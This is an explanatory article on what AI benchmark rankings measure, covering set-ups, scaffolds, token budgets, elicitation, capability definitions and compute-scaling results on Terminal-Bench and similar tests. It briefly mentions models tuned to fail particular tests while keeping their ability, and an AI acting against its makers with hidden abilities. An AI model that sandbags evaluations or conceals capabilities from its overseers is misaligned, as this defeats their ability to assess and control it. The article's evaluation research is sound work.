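# What AI benchmark rankings measure: performance in a given set-up and the capability a model may still hold

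## What does a benchmark ranking record?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies, universities and government bodies run AI models on the same tasks and publish the results as a ranking, or leaderboard. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the tasks range from answering multiple-choice science questions to repairing real software. Buyers consult the rankings, and governments use similar tests to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

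Each number in a ranking records performance, meaning how often a model succeeded under particular conditions. The number can change with the conditions while the model stays the same, so it does not by itself measure capability, meaning what the model can do, although readers tend to take it that way. A ranking shows very little of those conditions, and the easiest way to see them is to follow one task from start to finish.

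### From a task to a place in the ranking

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests whether a model can do technical work at a computer's command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four main parts of each task: a written instruction, an isolated software environment (a container) to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution. One task, query-optimize, requires a query in PostgreSQL, a common database system.

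The model itself is a very large table of numbers, its weights, which turn incoming text into outgoing text. It cannot press a key, so it needs a **scaffold**, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Terminal-Bench has a deliberately simple one, Terminus 2, and *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes its loop. The model writes keystrokes, and Terminus 2 types them into the container, waits a few seconds and returns whatever the terminal has printed to the model, which then writes the next keystrokes. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are commercial scaffolds.

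Testers limit how long the loop can run by setting a **token budget**, the amount of text, counted in word pieces, that a model may read and write on one task. According to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic allowed its Claude Mythos Preview a million tokens per task and at most 32,000 per reply when testing it on that earlier version. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives a fuller description of a run of the Chinese model Qwen3.7-plus, including the exact version of Claude Code, a limit of five hours per attempt, and the sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is. All of these details are part of the **set-up**, which is everything about a test apart from the model's weights, including the grading rule and any safeguards that block harmful answers.

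After the model stops, a grader scores its work. On Terminal-Bench the grader is a test suite that returns pass or fail. Grading can also be wrong. In version 2.0, the tests for the query-optimize task required output for a different system, Spark SQL, so a model could follow the instruction and fail. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the research organisation Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score.

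A model's answers vary between runs, so testers repeat every task. The official Terminal-Bench run command specifies a task set, an agent (the scaffold), a model and five attempts per task. With 89 tasks, that makes 445 trials. The score is the share of trials that succeed, so Mythos Preview's 82% is about 365 successes.

Sorting the scores gives the ranking. In mid-2026 the official list for Terminal-Bench 2.1 had OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex CLI, in first place with 83.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in Claude Code, in second with 83.1%. Each score had a margin of error of about two points, so the gap was too small to show which was better. Newer models have since scored higher. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra first with 87.4% in Codex CLI, while Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% in Terminus 2. Both organisations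 have now archived the benchmark in favour of harder ones.

### What the ranking holds fixed

Some notation helps here. Write *p*(*m*, *e*, *t*) for the chance that model *m*, in set-up *e*, passes task *t*. The score is the average of those chances over the task set *T*:

*S*(*m*, *e*, *T*) = average of *p*(*m*, *e*, *t*) over all tasks *t* in *T*

The published percentage is an estimate of *S* from a handful of attempts. To rank models, a tester fixes one set-up *e*₀ and one task set *T*₀ and sorts the models by *S*(*m*, *e*₀, *T*₀). The ranking shows how the score varies with the model *m*, but not how any model would score in another set-up *e*.

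Real rankings are often looser than that ideal case. Terminal-Bench ranks pairs of model and scaffold, so GPT-5.5 appears twice on the official list, at 83.4% in Codex CLI and at 78.2% in Terminus 2. Epoch AI republishes results from version 2.0 with only the best pair for each model. Each number in that table is therefore a model's highest score among the set-ups people happened to submit, though a reader could easily take it for a property of the model alone.

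The task set can also change. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 58% to 70.1% with the same weights. Eight of the repairs concerned time or hardware limits that were too tight for a valid solution to finish reliably. Such limits are part of the set-up, so the distinction between *e* and *T* is not exact.

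Researchers sometimes drop the set-up on purpose. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the equation

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how steeply the score climbs, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The equation has no term for the set-up, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they took from outside sources generally come from differing scaffolds. Any effect of a better scaffold must therefore end up in *C*, or in the error. For tracking progress over many years this seems a reasonable price, since the models in the data differ enormously. For a choice between two neighbours at the top of a list it is much less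 reasonable.

### Performance and capability

The word "capability" covers several things that are worth separating.

**As-deployed capability** is what a model achieves in a stated set-up, such as a product or a published benchmark run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, yet R&D World (2026) lists them at 84.3% and 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When Fable 5's safety filter fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the rest of the task. Each figure correctly describes a different product. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered.

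**Latent capability** is what a model could achieve in some other set-up but has not shown in the one tested. Somebody who had tested only Fable 5 would have missed whatever the same weights can do with the filter out of the way. (Whether an ability that nobody has yet drawn out is a fact about the model at all is a philosophical question, and not an easy one.)

**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and picking the best. A larger token budget often helps too. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. If a tester had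 run GPT-5.5 only in Terminus 2, the gap would have been at least about five points, because the model scored that much higher in Codex CLI.

**Maximal capability** is the best performance a model can reach within a stated limit on money, time, skill and further training. An example is the highest Terminal-Bench score that a team of three could get from a given model in a month with $100,000. The definition needs a limit because unlimited further training could turn a weak model into a strong one, and the result would no longer describe the original model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aimed for something similar in its elicitation guidelines: the capabilities that "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" would make accessible. It told evaluators to fix "spurious" failures, such as a refusal or an instruction that a bug had cut short, and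 to leave "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet confirmed the categories by experiment.

Finally, **propensity** is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question 1.6% of the time when given one kind of vague request. Adding a prompt that encouraged questions raised the rate to 38.4%, which shows that the model could already ask but mostly didn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same distinction and judges current tests to be unreliable measures of both capability and propensity.

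In practice a score mixes skills with propensities, since a grader marks a refusal the same as an honest failure. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges that it has no precise way to separate them. Its working definition is that a capability evaluation produces an *upper* bound on the score particular models will achieve. A leaderboard run does not meet that definition, because its score is a lower bound, showing that the model can do at least this well if it did not cheat or remember the answers.

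### Repeated attempts and the time horizon

The number of attempts is one part of the set-up whose effect anybody can work out on paper. **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

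If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 5% over five attempts, 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99^100), and 95% over three hundred. A tester who makes the usual five attempts will most likely see only failures and record a zero.

Terminal-Bench runs each task five times and averages the results, so its score is not a pass@5. An average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. Two models could both score 1% on a set of a hundred tasks, the first because it has a 1% chance of solving each task, the second because it always solves one task and never any other. With a hundred attempts at each task, the first would be expected to solve about 63 tasks, while the second would still solve one. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. It also counts a success even if nobody notices it, so it applies best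 where a person can easily check which attempt worked.

Results are also commonly stated as a **time horizon**, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. Models usually do the work much faster than a person would.

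### Two readers of one number

A company choosing a model to write its software wants to know the model's as-deployed capability in the company's own set-up, with its own tools and spending limits. A ranking helps to the extent that the tester's set-up and tasks resemble the company's, and they may not. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that benchmark tasks often diverge from what developers do, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles routine work. Latent capability that the company's engineers will never draw out is of no use to it. NIST, the American standards agency, intended the draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* partly for such buyers, and hopes it will inform procurement. A company misled by a ranking can also recover by trying the model for a few weeks and dropping it if it disappoints.

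An official judging whether a model is dangerous needs to know what the most determined user could get out of it. METR's guidelines give three reasons why an ordinary score is a poor guide to that: someone may steal the weights and train them further, many people will try many approaches once the model is in wide use, and the developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests while keeping most of its ability. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that a product team can try a system before deciding, while a regulator often needs evidence before the system is in use. He adds that the people harmed by a regulator's mistake usually had no part in the measurement.

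Using the same prompt for every model helps a reader who wants to compare models, but it can work against a reader who wants to assess danger, because that prompt may suit a given model badly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that every model be graded the same way but that prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. METR goes further for its own purpose. Its guidelines call for a declaration, which leaderboard rankings don't include, that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and doubt that another team could do significantly better.

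## Does a model have a capability apart from any test of it?

METR's declaration makes sense only if a model can have an ability that its testers failed to find. People commonly accept this about each other: a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, and a chess player who loses while running a fever hasn't forgotten the game. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to a language model, because nobody has settled which conditions would hide a model's ability the way sleep or fever hides a person's. Linguists and psychologists worked on versions of this problem for decades before language models existed, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

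### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it in practice. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, which Chomsky attributed to factors such as limited memory, distraction and error. He wanted linguists to work out the underlying system of rules.

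His best evidence comes from sentences that obey the rules of English but that most listeners can't understand. One has the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". With a pencil and some patience, a reader can work out that the students recognised a boy and the boy pointed out a man. The phrase follows the same rules as much easier sentences, but it overloads the reader's memory. Using a pencil changes the set-up, in the sense used here for AI models, without adding to the reader's knowledge of English.

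Chomsky doubted that any test could define competence. He thought it unlikely that anyone would find a fixed procedure that picked out all the grammatical sentences and no others, and he pointed out that any such procedure would need checking against what native speakers already know. Linguists can make that check, since they are often native speakers themselves. AI testers have borrowed the distinction between competence and performance, but they lack the evidence that made it usable in linguistics, because nobody has inside knowledge of what a model can do.

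The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued for applying the distinction between performance and competence to machines all the same. He drew on studies of infants and animals, who can't explain what they know either. Babies' poor control of their hands, for example, hides what they know about gravity. They drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about it, but when psychologists showed them a puppet show, they stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

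Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee they had arranged for a human family to raise. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

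Firestone found both outcomes among the image-recognition programs of the time. One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", an apparently bizarre error. When Zhou and Firestone had people label similar patterns from the program's own list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. But nine networks that Kim and colleagues trained did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could find no obstacle to explain that failure, since people and machines chose between the same two answers.

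Language models offer similar cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), drawing on work by Millière and Rathkopf, says a model's competence can be hidden by task demands beyond the competence being tested, limits on computing, and interference from other processes inside the model.

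It is hard to decide what counts as an obstacle. Chomsky placed memory outside linguistic competence. A tester could likewise blame memory when a model loses its place halfway through a long programming job, but the test may have been meant to measure whether the model can keep track of a long job. Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction between competence and performance is still in dispute. The distinction gives testers a good reason to look for obstacles, but no rule for telling an obstacle from a missing ability.

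### Typical and maximum performance

Psychologists who test people for jobs distinguish between what people do at their best and what they commonly do. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction, which does not depend on hidden knowledge, between tests of maximal performance and measures of typical behaviour. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied it to work in a study of supermarket cashiers. A cashier may process groceries much faster when a manager is timing them than on an ordinary afternoon.

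Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list the conditions Sackett and colleagues set for maximum performance: workers know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a period short enough to stay focused. Everyone then tries hard, so differences between workers mainly reflect ability, whereas on an ordinary day they also reflect effort.

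Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two computer retailers. Under maximum conditions the students put in more effort, and their performance depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill, as the theory predicts. The evidence from real cashiers is weaker. In a 1993 follow-up, DuBois, Sackett and colleagues found that general mental ability predicted maximum speed only slightly better than typical speed.

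Across many studies, the correlation between typical and maximum job performance is about 0.42, so either measure accounts for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in the other. A manager who ranks staff by a timed trial will often disagree with one who ranks them by their everyday work.

Typical performance resembles as-deployed capability, and maximum performance resembles maximal capability. But a cashier's maximum is fairly clear, because a cashier who is told to do their best mainly changes their effort, while their hands, till and training stay the same. A model's maximum is less clear, because a tester can change its tools, its token budget, the wording of the request and even its weights.

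### What the model would do if it tried

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition by Harding and Sharadin, who adapted an old philosophical account of human ability. A system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks matter, because Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has intentions. They count a model as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of what it writes. Spelled out, the definition runs as follows:

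A model can do X if there is some set-up in which its attempts at X reliably succeed across many test questions. An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

The last clause deals with coincidence. Suppose somebody tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin propose catching such cases by changing the input. A model that is adding will change its answer if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but keep it if the tester replaces "+" with "plus". The model told to reply "57" gives the same answer when the number changes, so the tester discards its reply before counting successes.

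A model might fail at long division unless the request opens with the line "You are the purser of a sailing ship", but solve 95 out of 100 new problems with that line. By Harding and Sharadin's definition it can divide, since one working set-up is enough. That seems right, because the line contains no arithmetic, so the skill must have come from the weights. But if a company's customers never include the line, its product will still fail at long division, so the model has the latent capability but not the as-deployed capability.

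The proposed test handles this case less well than the definition does. It requires answers to stay correct when wording irrelevant to the division problem changes, and the line about the ship is such wording. Accuracy falls sharply without that line, so a strict tester would have to discard all 95 successes. The tester could instead treat the line as part of the set-up, keep it fixed, and vary only the division problem. But that means deciding where the set-up ends and the question begins, which the definition doesn't specify. Harding and Sharadin offer their test as only one way of applying the definition, and they expect that some cases will require looking inside the model.

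A longer prompt makes it harder to tell whether the model has the capability. If the prompt lists the answers to the hundred problems, testing the model on new problems will reveal this. If it instead explains long division step by step, the model may solve new problems too, and it will then pass every check. Perhaps it should pass, but it has shown that it can follow a written procedure that the tester supplied.

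Safeguards are another hard case. Harding and Sharadin say that if a filter blocks every harmful answer, the model keeps the ability while the product lacks it. This fits the two Claude products that share one set of weights. But if training ensured that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin admit the difficulty and suggest requiring that some action that would lead to success be practically available to the model, where "available" depends on how likely the model is to take it.

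### What a success proves and a failure does not

In the notation introduced earlier, *p*(*m*, *e*, *t*) is the chance that model *m*, in set-up *e*, passes task *t*. Let *δ* be the lowest chance of success that counts as being able to do the task. Then

*m* can do *t* if *p*(*m*, *e*, *t*) ≥ *δ* for at least one permitted set-up *e*

One successful test proves that a model can do a task in at least one permitted set-up, but to disprove that claim, a tester would have to rule out every permitted set-up. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory bug) in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold from Google's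 Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt, so the original 5% was a valid lower bound but far below the model's limit.

Failures do set an upper bound within a single set-up. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a model fails all five independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 45%. After three hundred failures and no successes, the bound falls to about 1%. Both bounds apply only to the prompt, scaffold and budget used in the test.

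Barnett and Thiergart go further, writing that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the model lacks it. They are clearly right about conclusions drawn from a single standard run, but the claim seems too strong as a general rule. Nim's failure to learn grammar was informative because researchers had removed the most obvious obstacle. Similarly, if several skilled teams with generous budgets and different tools all fail to get a model to do a task, it is reasonable to think the model less likely to be capable of it. Barnett and Thiergart's reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it can be. This means a failure can't prove that the capability is absent, but it can still be evidence.

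A success is good evidence of a capability only if memorization and luck are unlikely explanations. If the answers have leaked into the training data, the model may only be reciting them. It may also have guessed. On ten questions with four options each, guessing has a 94% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.75^10), so one correct answer is almost no evidence of capability. A single working program of several hundred lines is strong evidence, because guessing would almost never produce it.

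A fair success can also prove less than it seems to. Barnett and Thiergart call a completed task conclusive, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* holds that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. They disagree mostly because they mean different things by an ability. Barnett and Thiergart mean specific feats, such as finding a certain type of security flaw. A capacity like understanding other people's beliefs is much broader, and a model could pass one test of it by a shortcut. Barnett and Thiergart themselves warn that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts similar results on more questions from that set, but is much less useful for predicting performance in real attacks.

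The choice of *δ* matters too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of success within a computing budget. Below a tiny value, *ε*, the task is effectively impossible for the model, and above *δ* the model solves it reliably. Lucky guesses fall between the two. A shop that lets a model handle refunds might set *δ* at 99%, while someone worried about instructions for a weapon might set it far lower, because a user who fails can ask again. Harding and Sharadin likewise allow the threshold to depend on the capability.

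### Why a maximum needs limits

Even if one good set-up is enough, defining a model's capability as its best score across all possible set-ups would give every model the same score.

A program that picks word pieces at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a one in 100,000^20, or one in 10^100, chance of producing a particular answer 20 pieces long. Because that chance isn't zero, the pass@k formula gives a probability of success that approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. With unlimited attempts, the program would get full marks on every written test. So would any language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, so ranking models by their best result over unlimited attempts would produce a tie. Someone would also have to pick out the right answer from all the wrong ones, and a person who could do that would often have little need for the model.

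Further training causes a similar problem because it can teach a model new skills or just the answers. The earlier example of a maximum, three people with a month and $100,000, doesn't prevent this. The team could train the model on the reference solutions to all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks until it memorized them. They might well get a near-perfect score but learn almost nothing about the model. The limits must therefore cover training data as well as money and time.

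Harding and Sharadin treat a model that has had further training as a new model. But they accept light training as indirect evidence about the old one, because a skill that appears after very little extra computing was probably there already. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the skill is to elicit. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether training has uncovered an ability or created it.

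Help from the tester also needs a limit. An expert who reads each failed attempt, points out the mistake and asks again can steer a weak model to a good answer, but that result reflects the expert's ability as well as the model's.

A usable maximum therefore comes with a list of limits, *L*. Let *E*(*L*) be all the set-ups that respect those limits, including retrained versions of the model if *L* allows them. Then

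*C*(*m*, *T*, *L*) = the highest *S*(*m*, *e*, *T*) over all set-ups *e* in *E*(*L*)

The limits might be a hundred attempts per task with no access to the grader when choosing among them, $10,000 of computing, a thousand training examples with none from the benchmark, and no hints from anyone who has seen the solutions. Loosening a limit can never lower *C*, because every set-up that was allowed before is still allowed. Any fair score obtained within the limits is a lower bound on *C*, apart from sampling error. Nobody can calculate *C* outright, because there are too many set-ups to try, but it has a definite value, and anyone who thinks a published estimate is too low can try to find an allowed set-up that scores higher.

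The right limits depend on the purpose. Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, testers need only consider what people could get out of a model, so the resources of the likely attackers set the limits. They see no such limit for a system that acts on its own against its makers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester has drawn out.

### Is there anything behind the scores?

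A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that "capability" names anything real. There is a vast table of chances, *p*(*m*, *e*, *t*), of which testers have measured a few entries, and the maximum is just the best average in some region of the table. The sceptic sees no reason to add that the model *has* something. Some schools of linguistics likewise do without the distinction between competence and performance. The doubters also have a fair complaint. Someone who believes in a hidden ability can attribute every failure to an obstacle and every unwelcome success to coincidence, until no result could prove them wrong.

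The most extreme scepticism, though, is hard to maintain. If only the measured entries are real, then we can learn nothing about the 446th trial on Terminal-Bench from the first 445, and nobody has a reason to read the ranking. A sceptic who accepts a prediction about the next trial, or about a similar task, has already gone beyond the measurements. The remaining disagreement is about how far such predictions can extend.

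Psychologists cannot observe a person's arithmetical ability directly, so they infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers to many questions. Item response theory, the standard mathematics for this, gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to AI benchmarks has the same form. With *α* set to 1, a model should score about 88% on a benchmark whose difficulty is two units below the model's capability, and about 12% on one two units above it. If a model did well on the hard benchmarks and badly on the easy ones, no value of its capability, *C*, would fit. Claims about a latent trait of this sort can therefore be tested and found false, which answers the sceptic's complaint.

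A newer system called ADeLe gives each model a profile of its abilities instead of a single number. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, ADeLe rates each task on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Once a model has attempted enough rated tasks, the researchers can build its profile and use it to predict how the model will do on new tasks. Successful predictions are the best reason to think that the profile describes the model and doesn't merely summarise its test results.

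In people, patterns across tests can separate what someone can do from what they will do. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (2008) found that tests of knowledge and skill grouped on one underlying factor and measures of motivation on another, and that the two factors had a correlation of 0.44. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, want something comparable for AI. They point out that a correct answer may come from robust reasoning, memory or coincidence, and that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. They propose varying the conditions systematically, for example by having a user insist on something false, and inferring a model's stable tendencies from how its answers change.

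Varying the conditions matters because latent-trait methods predict performance on new tasks better than performance in new set-ups. Suppose testers estimate a model's ability from ten thousand tasks, all run with the same prompt and a small token budget. The estimate may predict performance on the next thousand tasks very well if the prompt and budget stay the same. But testers cannot use it to predict how the model would perform with ten times the budget, and would have to run the model again to find out.

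## How much does a score rise with more computing?

When testers rerun models with much larger token budgets, scores rise by anywhere from almost nothing to about twelve percentage points. The gain depends on the benchmark and on how generous the original budget was, so readers can't predict it from a single score. They can see it on a **capability curve**, which plots a model's score against its computing budget.

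In the notation used so far, a tester holds the model *m*, the task set *T* and the rest of the set-up *e* fixed and changes only the budget *b*, which gives a curve *S*(*b*). Testers usually draw the budget on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten, because gains tend to come from multiplying the budget. In hacking tests, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. As a formula,

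*S*(*b*) = *S*(*b*₀) + *c* · log₂(*b*/*b*₀)

where *b*₀ is the starting budget and *c* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *c* is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The formula has to break down eventually, since no score can pass 100%, and many real curves flatten long before that.

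If the curve is still rising when the tester stops, more tokens would probably have raised the score.

### Turning a curve into one number

A model might score 40% with a million tokens per task, 50% with ten million and 60% with a hundred million. A ranking needs one number per model, so whoever compiles it has to summarise this curve. METR set out several ways to do this in a note of July 2026.

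Most testers report the score at a fixed budget of tokens, money or time, such as 50% at ten million tokens. METR considers this good enough when the score levels off at a low budget, because any sensible budget then gives nearly the same result. If the score keeps rising as the budget grows, the reported result depends heavily on the budget the tester happened to pick.

Testers can instead report the score at the plateau, where more computing adds very little. The imaginary model's score doesn't level off in the range tested, so it has no plateau score to report. Even when a model's score does level off, the tester has to decide how small the gains must be to count as a plateau.

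A tester can also fix the score and report how many tokens it takes to reach it. A score of 60%, for example, takes a hundred million tokens. This is useful for finding out how quickly AI is getting cheaper. But it produces no figure for a model that never reaches 60%, and METR sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent.

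A model's performance can also be compared with a person's at the same budget. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as the person. It exists because models tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If a model does better at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

### What larger budgets added

The widest comparison of capability curves also comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks:

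- Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 86 of its 89 tasks
- SWE-Bench Pro, which requires changes to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, of which they used 12
- Humanity's Last Exam, with questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench Hard, which marks replies in medical conversations against checklists written by physicians

They used 100 tasks unless another number is given above. They removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with many tries could work through the options.

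Every model ran in the same plain scaffold, with three changes from ordinary testing. Each run had a larger budget, between 5 and 30 million tokens. Because a model can only read a limited amount at once, it summarized its earlier steps whenever the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, then continued from the summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try a different approach.

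In half of the runs, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received a message saying whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A separate language model stopped a run after three or more consecutive answers that meant the same thing. The main experiment had five runs per task in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

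McFadyen and colleagues also used hacking tests that AISI had already run, again with five runs per task. Ten models attempted 71 short puzzles with up to 50 million tokens each, and five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens.

To draw a curve, the researchers noted how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. The height of the curve at a million tokens is the average score reached within the first million tokens of much longer runs. The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. It may also be too low at small token counts. METR points out that a worker who expects to have a week will start differently from one who expects to have a day, and a model that knew it had only a million tokens might use them better. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is.

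The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from the usual budget to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain when told if right | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
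| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two large gains are also the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues give a margin of error of 11 points for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points.

The small gain on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect its budget, which rose by only 37%. If each benchmark's gain is spread evenly over its increase in budget, a tenfold increase adds about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on Terminal-Bench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. By this measure, Terminal-Bench is much closer to FrontierMath than to SWE-Bench Pro. The Terminal-Bench rate is rough because it comes from a narrow part of the curve, but it is consistent with the researchers' finding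 that none of the six Terminal-Bench curves was flat at the edge of the tested range. They counted a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase.

HealthBench scores stayed flat for every model, apparently because the models ran out of new answers. When models didn't know their scores, every run ended because the model kept giving the same answer, which left most of the ten million tokens unused. This is good evidence that these models had nothing further to try in this scaffold, but weaker evidence about what they would achieve in a set-up that kept them working productively.

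### A million tokens or seven

AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, seems to contradict the table. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%.

The two figures start from different places. Terminal-Bench limits each task by time, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, and SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns a model may take. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens using their own runs, which gave a range of roughly 1 to 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They then measured the gain from the top of each range, whereas the summary measured it from near the bottom. Both can be right if most of the improvement comes early, before the point where the table begins. (AISI doesn't say whether its 25% is in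 percentage points or relative to the earlier score, so subtracting one figure from the other would be unwise.)

The lower starting point may often be more relevant to readers of the Terminal-Bench ranking. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks allow much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7.3 million. Many of those tasks may need no more than that, but for any that do, the table's 1.3 points will understate how much the time limit lowers the score.

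Readers often can't tell where a published score lies on its curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards that gave results on these benchmarks, and 42 stated no token limit.

### One long run or ten short ones

With a large token budget, a model can work longer on a problem within a single run, and it can correct its mistakes if it is allowed to resubmit. Evaluators can instead divide the same tokens among several independent runs. AISI calls the first use serial and the second parallel.

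McFadyen and colleagues compared them by either giving each task's total budget to one run or splitting it equally among ten. They counted the task as solved if any run solved it, which is pass@10 with the total budget held constant. The next table shows the results and how many points models gained by resubmitting, from their first answer to their best.

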